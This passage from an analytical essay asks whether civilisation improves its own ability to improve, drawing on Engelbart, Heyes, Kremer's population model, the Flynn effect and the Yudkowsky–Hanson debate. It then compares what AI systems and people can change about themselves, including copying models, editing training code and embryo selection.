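Engelbart's laboratory followed the plan by building NLS, a computer system with a mouse, windows and linked documents, in the mid-1960s and using it for its own work. Engelbart's 1968 demonstration of the system became famous. The institute's *On Bootstrapping Our Collective IQ* credits his strategy with more than a decade of inventions, which ended when the funders withdrew. By then the industry preferred personal computers and office automation.

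This is encouraging but weak evidence that the strategy worked. The institute exists to promote Engelbart's ideas, and a talented team in a new field might have invented as much without those ideas. Nobody ran a similar laboratory without the C activity for comparison. Unlike the mouse and the window, the strategy did not spread around the world. When Engelbart spoke at Stanford in 1998, the host said that the industry "still hasn't figured out how to use" ideas that were 30 years old, according to *Bootstrapping Our Collective Intelligence* (Engelbart and Ruilifson, 1999). In *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2003), he was still asking for investment in the strategy.

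### Heyes's cognitive gadgets

Engelbart's tools were mostly outside the head, but the psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that culture also builds tools inside it. In *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets* (Heyes, 2019), she claims that people inherit from their culture many of the mental mechanisms that process facts and beliefs, as well as the facts and beliefs themselves. A new way of thinking spreads when the people who have it attract more students, whether or not they have more children.

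Heyes argues that genes supply a "starter kit" that differs only slightly from a chimpanzee's. People are friendlier than other apes, pay more attention to faces and voices, and have more powerful general abilities to learn and to control their behaviour. As children interact with other people, they use this kit to build specialised mechanisms, which Heyes calls cognitive gadgets.

Reading is Heyes's clearest example. Writing is only 5,000 to 6,000 years old, which is too recent for genes to have evolved specifically for reading. Imitation is more controversial. A baby can see someone else's smile but not its own, so it is hard to explain how the baby could match the two without an inborn mechanism. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature* summarises Heyes's answer that babies learn the match by association. When a parent smiles back at a smiling baby, the baby sees a smile while feeling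 itself make one.

*The cultural evolution of teaching* extends the argument to teaching. Children may learn to teach by watching and interacting with people who teach well, picking up skills such as spotting a beginner's mistakes. Teaching is the proposed gadget that matters most for recursion, because better teaching would help people pass on every skill, including teaching itself. Chalmers's critic imagined this loop causing a "teaching explosion", but none has happened.

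### What learning to read does to the brain

Brain scans confirm that learning to read changes how the brain responds to language, as well as what people know. In 2010 Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned 63 adults in Brazil and Portugal. Ten could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In the readers, written words produced a much stronger response in a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere. Their brains also responded more strongly to spoken sentences. The people who had learned as adults showed most of the same changes.

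Adults who never learned to read also tend to be poorer, which could explain some of the differences. Training studies avoid this problem. In 2017 Michael Skeide and colleagues reported that six months of reading lessons for adults in rural India changed how visual areas of the brain worked with deeper ones.

It is less clear whether reading takes over space that the brain used for something else. Dehaene's team found that the word region responded slightly less to faces in people who could read. In 2019 Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues looked for such a loss in a larger group in India and didn't find one.

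Biology still strongly influences where this region develops. It appears in nearly the same place in people who read Chinese and people who read English. In a 2016 study, Zeynep Saygin and colleagues scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The connections in a child's brain at five predicted where the word region would later be. Dehaene's explanation is that reading reuses an area that evolved to recognise objects. This is compatible with Heyes's view, because she accepts that children build gadgets out of inherited parts.

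### Are these mechanisms innate?

Critics mostly accept Heyes's account of reading but reject it for older abilities. *Cognitive gadgets* (2019), a commentary on her work, calls the theory "provocative but flawed" and accuses her of choosing evidence selectively. It cites twin studies, which can show that genes explain part of the variation in children's ability to imitate. This objection is weaker than it seems, because genes also explain much of the variation in how well children read, and nobody thinks reading evolved genetically.

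Experiments with newborns should be more decisive, because newborns have had little time to learn by association. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied an adult who stuck out their tongue. But in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues followed 106 babies through their first nine weeks and found no sign that they imitated any of the gestures tested. Meltzoff and others dispute that study's methods.

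Older infants copy even pointless actions, such as tapping a box before opening it. *Biological adaptations for cultural transmission?* describes this as one of the main kinds of evidence that people evolved special abilities for learning from others. But infants could have learned to copy by the time researchers test them.

Language is the hardest case for Heyes's theory. From the late 1970s, deaf children at new schools in Nicaragua created a sign language with its own grammar, although nobody around them knew a full sign language. Heyes is also more tentative about language than about imitation.

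The argument that civilisation improves itself doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Reading alone shows that culture can pass on a new mental mechanism, and this mechanism has helped people make nearly every later invention. But reading, like braille, doesn't change the rules by which the brain adapts, and every child needs years of lessons to build the mechanism again.

### Kremer's test for acceleration

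If civilisation has been improving its ability to improve, progress should have sped up over history. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer tested this using estimates of world population going back a million years. His reasoning, slightly simplified, was:

1. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Technology therefore improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population.
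2. Before modern times, better technology produced more food, and more food allowed more people to survive. Population therefore rose with technology.
3. The growth rate of the population should then be proportional to its size, P.

In symbols, dP/dt = kP². This is the growth equation with a returns exponent of 2, so each doubling should take half as long as the one before. The table uses Kremer's population figures up to 1970 and recent United Nations estimates for 2026.

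| Period | Population at the start | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC to AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% |
| AD 1 to 1000 | 170 million | 0.04% |
| 1000 to 1500 | 265 million | 0.09% |
| 1500 to 1800 | 425 million | 0.25% |
| 1800 to 1900 | 900 million | 0.59% |
| 1900 to 1960 | 1.6 billion | 1.0% |
| 1960 to 1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% |
| 2026 | 8.3 billion | About 0.8% |

The pattern fits well from AD 1000 to the 1960s. Between 1500 and 1970, the growth rate stayed close to 0.6% for every billion people alive. The first millennium AD doesn't fit, because the population was more than three times as large as in 1000 BC but grew only a third as fast.

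Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC. By 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had about five people per square kilometre, the Americas 0.4 and Australia 0.03. The regions that started with more people had apparently made more technological progress. But the larger regions also had more kinds of plants and animals that people could farm, and a handful of regions is a small sample.

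In Tasmania, which had only a few thousand people, improvement from one generation to the next may have reversed. The islanders stopped making bone tools and catching fish. In 2004 Joseph Henrich argued that a small group can lose a difficult skill because it has too few experts for learners to copy. Other researchers think the islanders had good reasons to give up these activities, such as having better food available.

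More people don't always produce better thinking. MIRI recalls a game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best chess player, beat thousands of opponents who chose their moves together online. Crivello mentions that 1.2 million people jointly controlling a Pokémon video game took 394 hours to finish it, while a child needs about 25. People who work on separate ideas and share the results interfere with each other much less, and this is closer to what Kremer's model assumes.

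### Disputes over the data and the break in the 1960s

Much of this depends on population figures that are partly guesswork. Few countries held a proper census before 1800. In 2023 the economic historian Timothy Guinnane argued that many of the estimates in the standard sources have no real evidence behind them. If historians fill the gaps by assuming smooth growth, part of the pattern in the data comes from that assumption.

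Ben Garfinkel argued in 2020 that the evidence fits another account about as well, in which growth was slow and fairly steady for thousands of years, then jumped to a new level with the Industrial Revolution. If so, the modern acceleration was a one-off change rather than the result of a loop that had been gaining strength since prehistory. The two accounts give different forecasts, because only a loop would tend to keep accelerating growth.

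The recent record is much more reliable and clearly departs from Kremer's pattern. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to past population figures and calculated, partly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. On that day there were about 8.3 billion people, and the growth rate had been falling for some 60 years.

The second step of Kremer's argument, that better technology leads to more people, was no longer true. As people grew richer, became better educated and gained access to contraception, they chose to have fewer children, so better technology raised incomes instead of population. Kremer's full model allows for this, predicting that population growth slows once incomes are high enough.

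Incomes have kept rising, but economic growth has not kept accelerating in percentage terms. In 2020 David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, and its central projection had output reaching infinity in 2047. But the model also predicted faster growth after about 1970 than the world achieved.

### The Flynn effect

Rising scores on intelligence tests once suggested that civilisation was also improving the minds it depends on. In the 1980s James Flynn showed that people in many countries scored higher than earlier generations on the same tests. In 2015 Jakob Pietschnig and Martin Voracek pooled results from almost four million people in 31 countries, tested between 1909 and 2013, and found that scores had risen by about 2.8 IQ points per decade.

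If general intelligence had risen this much, the average person in 1910 would have scored about 70 by modern standards, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. That is hard to believe. Scores also rose unevenly, by 4.1 points per decade on tests of abstract reasoning but only 2.1 on tests of acquired knowledge.

Flynn thought that schooling and modern work had taught people to use abstract categories. He suggested that someone in 1900, if asked what a dog and a rabbit have in common, might have answered that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. On the test, the answer that earns full marks is that both are mammals. If Flynn was right, the Flynn effect is more like the spread of one of Heyes's gadgets than an improvement in the brain.

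Scores have since fallen in several countries, including Norway, Denmark and Finland. In 2018 Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg studied the tests that Norwegian men take before military service. Scores rose among men born up to about 1975, then declined among those born later. The same pattern appeared when they compared brothers, so changes in which families had children cannot explain it. The cause must be environmental, but researchers don't agree on what it is. If cleverer people ever built a society that made their children cleverer still, that feedback loop was too weak to keep scores rising in those countries.

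### Is scientific progress linear?

In an excerpt from the same interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet defends his claim that science makes only linear progress, even though its resources grow exponentially. Counts of papers and patents rise exponentially, but he says they measure how many people work in science, not how much they discover. He compares science to a device whose engine pushes harder the more it accelerates, but which air friction would still hold to some top speed.

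Chollet's evidence is a 2018 survey by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen, who asked scientists which of two Nobel-winning discoveries in their field was more important. He describes the results as flat in every discipline. According to Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, they varied more. Physicists preferred discoveries from the 1910s to the 1930s, and their ratings mostly fell for later discoveries. In chemistry and medicine, discoveries from the second half of the century were rated higher than those from the first, though with no clear trend after 1950.

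The survey is a poor way to distinguish linear from exponential progress. Each field gets at most one prize a year, so if the number of equally important discoveries doubled, the survey's results would hardly change. Clancy reasonably counters that the best discovery from a larger pool should be more impressive, and that the survey doesn't show this. The survey also stops at the end of the 1980s. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes the explanation that only three discoveries made since 1990 had yet won a prize.

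Other measures also suggest that discoveries of a given size take more effort than they used to. Clancy reports that scientists cite a shrinking share of recent papers, and so do inventors in their patents. The number of distinct topics in a fixed sample of paper titles stopped rising some time after the 1970s. Each of these trends could have another cause, such as an ageing workforce that prefers familiar work, but they mostly support the same conclusion.

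Yudkowsky answers in the MIRI reply that Chollet's claim is "falsified by a graph of world GDP on almost any timescale". Economic output has grown exponentially, not linearly. But output is also an imperfect measure of science. The science writer Philip Ball points out that evidence for the Big Bang and the discovery of the Higgs boson did little for the economy.

As with chess ratings, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. The highest female life expectancy of any country rose linearly from 1840 to 2000, by about three months a year. But an adult's risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so adding eight years to adult life requires cutting the risk at every age by about half. A steady gain in years therefore requires an exponential fall in death rates.

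Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agrees with parts of Chollet's essay but says that scientific progress has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, quantum physics led to better computers, which physicists now use for simulations. This shows that a feedback loop exists, which Chollet also accepts, but not that the loop is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

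Chollet's argument has another weakness. He suggests that progress stays linear because the scientific community expects it to. If people invested less, easier discoveries would remain available until someone made them. But if society adjusts its effort to keep progress steady, we can learn little from past progress about how fast science could advance with much more effort.

Chollet is probably wrong that progress has been linear in every useful sense. But steady exponential growth doesn't mean that the growth rate is rising, and world GDP since about 1970 shows no sign of a strengthening feedback loop.

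### AI as the next step

In passages quoted in the MIRI reply, Chollet says that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI and then use it to improve later AIs, with progress continuing at the same roughly linear pace. Crivello also sees AI as a continuation of history, but thinks that history has been accelerating and that we are already living in the singularity. They draw opposite forecasts from the same idea, so we can't infer how fast the next steps will come just from calling AI the latest step. Yudkowsky adds that a nuclear weapon also runs on an ordinary feedback loop, but a much faster one than those we are used to.

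Kremer's model gives a more specific reason to expect a change. Acceleration faded when better technology stopped producing more people to have ideas. If AI systems can do research, better technology will again produce more researchers, without the twenty years it takes a person to grow up. This would restore the feedback that ended in the 1960s, but only to the extent that AI can do research without people.

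AI laboratories are already following much of Engelbart's plan. They automated programming early and use the resulting tools in their own research. The important difference is that Engelbart wanted to make people more effective, so the pace of improvement would always depend on how quickly people could learn to use the new tools.

If AI development is part of the same process, history also offers some evidence about its limits. For thousands of years, people have used earlier improvements to make new ones without reaching a fundamental limit, even though nobody could redesign the human brain. But growth has slowed when something it depended on stopped keeping up, as births did after the 1960s. AI progress could slow in the same way if chips, electricity or people to judge the results ran short.

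## What can a machine change about itself that a person cannot?

Nobody has redesigned an adult human brain, but AI systems already write code that affects how later AI systems learn. The table compares what people and AI systems can change about themselves at the four levels.

| What changes | An AI system | A person |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Developers can copy everything a model has learned in minutes | Every child has to start from the beginning |
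| Methods | An agent can rewrite its scaffold and compare many versions on the same tasks | A student can adopt a better study method, but can try only a few in a lifetime |
| Learning mechanism | An AI can edit the training code, which affects the next model | Brain training and drugs have had little or no lasting effect |
| Hardware or brain | Developers can move a model to faster chips or give it more of them | An adult can use a computer, but can't enlarge or speed up the brain |

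### Yudkowsky on the brain's fixed design

Yudkowsky's 2008 case for an intelligence explosion relied on the claim that human culture had improved nearly everything except the brain. Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to build the brain, which has hardly changed in the last ten thousand. People used their brains to discover facts, such as how gravity works, and ways of discovering more facts, such as mathematics and science. These discoveries helped feed more people and pay for more scientists, but the scientists still had the same kind of brain.

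Unlike a person, an AI might be able to change how its own memory works. Suppose it uses some algorithm to store and retrieve its memories, and someone asks it to write a better one. This is an ordinary programming task, like writing a chess program. But if the AI succeeds, it can install the new algorithm in itself and start its next task with a better memory.

Yudkowsky compared an AI improving itself to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If a $100 bond pays 10% a year, an owner who spends the interest receives $500 over 50 years. An owner who reinvests it ends up with about $11,700. Yudkowsky used the comparison to explain why past growth is a poor guide to what happens once the results of thinking can improve the thinker. He didn't think anyone could forecast an AI's progress with such a simple equation.

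He also argued that better brains had not been hard for evolution to produce. The human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and it evolved in a few million years, without foresight and with no sign of slowing down. But one reader pointed out that conditions may have favoured intelligence for a while, and that only a species that had benefited would be around to discuss it. We can learn from the evolutionary record that there was room for improvement above the chimpanzee's level, but little about how much there is above ours.

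Another reader objected that brains have long influenced the design of brains, because people choose their mates. Yudkowsky replied that this doesn't give evolution any foresight, because prehistoric women did not choose mates on the grounds that a slight change in a man's visual cortex would make later mutations more useful.

This is a good argument against treating human history as an upper limit on how fast machines could improve. But it doesn't show how much a machine would gain by redesigning itself, which was the main disagreement between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson.

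### Hanson's reply

Hanson debated Yudkowsky in writing in 2008 and in person in 2011. He accepted that an AI's ability to change its own design would be new, but he thought it unlikely to cause a large, lasting jump in the growth rate without some special reason. Dozens of new influences on growth had come and gone over the last few million years, and he counted only three such jumps, which came with the first humans, farming and industry. He thought all three happened mainly because people found better ways to share innovations.

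He compared minds to cities. The land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised. But nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to discover a better theory. Cities work well because many people get many details right. If minds are similar, most of an AI's ability will come from a lot of knowledge and small improvements, which developers can share. No single system could then get far ahead by redesigning itself.

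Yudkowsky's best counterexample was the chimpanzee. Chimpanzee brains have much the same anatomy as ours, but no amount of teaching will make a chimpanzee a scientist, so he argued that the design of a mind must matter a great deal. Hanson answered that humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate culture, and that culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it.

Later developments gave both Yudkowsky and Hanson some support. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind most language models. The new architecture made a very large difference, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But rival developers soon adopted it, and the models get much of their ability from an enormous amount of human writing, which is closer to Hanson's view.

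Hanson and Yudkowsky also made poor guesses about how AI would develop. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, and he admired Cyc, Lenat's later project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky rejected neural networks.

So far, AI has mostly improved in the way Hanson described, through many contributions that spread between laboratories. But people made most of the design decisions, so this history isn't a good test of what would happen if AI systems made them.

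### Copying and inheritance

The machine's clearest advantage is that a trained model is a file that can be copied. Copying a model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, takes about 13 minutes over a connection that carries ten billion bits a second. The copy can immediately do whatever the original can, whereas each new surgeon needs more than ten years of training after leaving school.

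People can't copy each other's knowledge directly. The physicist David Deutsch (2019) argues that they learn by guessing what others are doing and then criticising their guesses. For example, an apprentice who sees a carpenter tap a joint before gluing it has to work out whether the tap matters. This is slow, but it gives each generation a chance to notice mistakes, whereas an exact copy of a model has all the original's faults.

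A child inherits none of what its parents learned, because learning a language or a trade doesn't write it into the genes they pass on. The human genome has about three billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes, but the brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so experience has to determine most of their details. Developers, by contrast, can start training a new model from the weights of an old one.

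They can do this easily only if the design stays the same. If the new network has a different shape, the old weights generally don't fit, so developers often start again from random ones. They can still train the new model on the old one's output, a method called distillation, which passes on much of what the old model learned. *AI self-improvement is possible*, an online essay, explains that the probabilities the old model gives to wrong answers can be useful. Suppose the old model looks at a photograph of a wolf and gives a probability of 90% to "wolf", 9% to "dog" and almost nothing to "teapot". The new model learns from this that wolves look like dogs, which the correct answer alone would not have taught it.

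Combining what different copies have learned is harder than making the copies. If a thousand copies each learn a different job, averaging their weights may produce a model that does all the jobs badly. Developers can instead train the next model on records of all the copies' work, so it can start with experience from all thousand jobs, whereas a child is not born with what adults have learned.

### Testing many versions

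Machines are also much easier to experiment on. Suppose a new teaching method raises children's scores by a tenth of a standard deviation. Children differ so much that researchers would need about 1,600 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. An AI laboratory can give two versions of an agent the same tasks from the same starting point, which removes much of this variation.

A machine can also train thousands of small networks with different settings and keep only the best, which people could not do with children. But full-sized models cost far too much to train by the thousand, and results from small models don't always hold for larger ones.

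### Speed and hardware

*AI self-improvement is possible* notes that electrical signals travel about a million times as fast in wires as in nerve cells. A transistor can also switch more than ten million times as fast as a nerve cell can pass a signal to another. These figures exaggerate the difference in thinking speed, because a chip has to do billions of calculations for each word a large model produces. A model that writes 100 tokens a second produces about 75 words a second, roughly 30 times as fast as a person talks. That is still a large advantage, especially since the model doesn't need to sleep.

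The essay also estimates that a machine could go through the equivalent of a human childhood in five minutes to a day. The lower figure is close to 20 years divided by a million. Large models take weeks or months to train, so the estimate is of little practical use.

The essay's argument implies that people change their own learning mechanism at least once. Children take longer than other animals to learn to walk, although their reactions are about as fast as those of animals of similar size. The essay infers that a child's brain spends this time building better learning systems for itself. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that human babies have to be born with immature brains because a larger head wouldn't fit through the birth canal. The essay reaches its conclusion by ruling out a few alternatives, which is weak evidence when so little is known about how the brain develops.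 Even if the conclusion is right, the process is unconscious and adults can't repeat it.

Twice as many chips can immediately run twice as many copies of a model, or let one copy explore more possible answers. Enlarging the network itself takes longer, because a larger network needs more training before it is useful. An adult's brain is limited to about 20 watts. A person can buy more computers, but has to communicate with them through eyes and fingers.

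### What a language model can't do to itself

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI could read its own program and replace the parts that worked badly. A language model can do this with its scaffold and its training code, but most of its abilities are in its weights. Reading the weights would help it little, just as a map of every connection in the brain would do little for a person who wanted a better memory.

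Researchers can make small changes to weights directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. This changed one piece of knowledge, which is far less than making the model better at learning. Engineers have also built networks that generate the weights of other networks, but *AI self-improvement is possible* acknowledges that these generators have been hard to get working well.

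An AI that improves the training code usually improves its successor, while its own weights stay the same. People could in principle do something similar by changing their children's biology, so the contrast between AI and people is smaller than Yudkowsky's example suggests. The remaining differences are how much each generation improves, how much it inherits and how long it takes.

### Embryo selection

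Parents who use in vitro fertilisation (IVF) often have several embryos to choose from. Some companies offer to rank them by genetic scores, including scores for intelligence. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is

gain = i × 15 × √(R²/2)

Here i is how many standard deviations the best of n embryos is likely to be above their average, which is about 1.54 for ten embryos. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the differences in IQ between people that the score can predict. The formula divides R² by 2 because siblings' genes vary only about half as much as those of unrelated people.

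If a score explains 10% of the differences in IQ, the best of ten embryos should be about 5 IQ points above the average (1.54 × 15 × √0.05). The last column assumes a perfect score, and that genes account for half of the differences and their effects add up. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom published the same results for that case in 2014.

| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score explains 10% | Gain with a perfect score |
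|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 8.4 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 24.3 |

Adding more embryos brings diminishing returns. Going from 10 to 100 adds only 3 points with the 10% score, and most couples have far fewer than ten embryos that could lead to a birth. Genetic scores also tend to work less well for comparing siblings than for comparing strangers. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that, with the scores then available, the best embryo would be only about 2.5 points above the average.

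Suppose, optimistically, that each round adds 5 points and a generation takes 30 years. A gain of 30 points would then take six rounds, or 180 years, and both parents of every child would have to come from selected families. A laboratory that trained a new model every six months would produce 360 models in that time.

Repeating selection also doesn't make it recursive, because each round raises intelligence by about the same amount, or less as the useful genetic differences run out. It would become recursive if the more intelligent children grew up to invent better methods of selection. This is possible, but they couldn't start for about 25 years.

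Scientists might shorten the rounds by growing eggs and sperm from an embryo's stem cells, combining them into new embryos and selecting again. They have produced mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but the human version is much less advanced. Five rounds in a laboratory might take only a few years and, with a perfect score, add a total of 58 points. But the selected person would still have to grow up before contributing to the next improvement, whereas a new AI model can start work as soon as its training ends.

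### Gene editing

Gene editing could give a child useful variants that neither parent has. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, whom he had tried to make resistant to HIV. Intelligence would be much harder to edit for, because it depends on thousands of variants that mostly have tiny effects. If each edit added 0.2 IQ points, a gain of 15 points would take 75 edits. Geneticists also often can't tell which of several neighbouring variants causes an effect, and each additional edit increases the risk of damaging something else.

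Doctors can edit some cells in living people too. In 2025 a team in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a severe liver disorder by correcting his particular mutation, with a therapy designed in about six months. An adult's brain would be harder to improve this way, because genes have already guided its growth and experience has shaped its connections. Still, nothing in physics prevents people from changing their own brains. They lack the knowledge and tools, which an advanced AI might help them acquire.

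### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks that people already have the most important ability a mind can have. He calls them universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that has an explanation. Machines could be faster and have more memory, but no machine could understand something that people never could. His argument, which he sets out in Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, runs roughly as follows:

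1. The brain is a general-purpose computer, so it can run any program if it has enough time and memory. (Seldom contested.)
2. The hardware of different minds can therefore limit them only in speed and memory. (Follows from the first step.)
3. People can add speed and memory by using the same technology as machines. (Contested.)
4. With enough of both, people can understand anything that another mind can. (Contested.)
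5. There is therefore no kind of understanding that only machines could have. (The conclusion.)

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply that this amounts to claiming the world isn't explicable, which he likens to believing in the supernatural. This reply goes too far, because something could have a good explanation that is too complicated for a human brain.

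Patel objects that people differ too much for all of them to be universal. More than a fifth of American adults score at the lowest level on a literacy survey, where they may be unable to add up a bank deposit slip. Deutsch answers that this reflects their culture and what they have wanted to learn, not their brains. Patel replies that the IQs of identical twins raised in different families have a correlation of about 0.8. Deutsch suggests that parents may respond, without noticing, to some trait that the twins share. That is possible, but different families would have to respond to the same unknown trait in much the same way. Genetic differences between brains are a simpler explanation. These differences would not refute Deutsch's main claim, though, because it is about what people could do with as much time and memory as they needed, and IQ tests limit their time.

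The fourth step is the weakest. With a big enough notebook, a person could follow a program that speaks Mandarin without understanding any Mandarin. Participants in the forum discussion used examples like this to argue that running a program is different from understanding what it does. A defender replied that Deutsch doesn't confuse the two. But if understanding requires more than computation, the fact that brains are general-purpose computers doesn't show that people can understand everything. People can't test that claim by looking for counterexamples either, since nobody can think of an idea that people can't think of.

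One participant accepted that people could come to understand anything if engineers gradually connected better hardware to their brains. But such a person might be no more able to explain what they understood to us than we are to explain semiconductor physics to a kindergartner. If people need to enhance their brains this much, Deutsch's claim is about what they could become.

Even if Deutsch is right, differences in speed and memory could matter a great deal. Suppose the explanation of some result fills ten million pages. Someone who read 100 pages a day would need about 274 years to finish it, while a machine that read a thousand times as fast would need 100 days. Good's argument requires a machine that far surpasses people at intellectual work, and a machine could surpass them without any new kind of understanding.

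The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch as saying that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", rather than turning prompts into output. By this standard, a model that works only on problems people give it isn't a general intelligence, however good its answers are. But it could still help build a better successor, as long as people kept choosing the problems.
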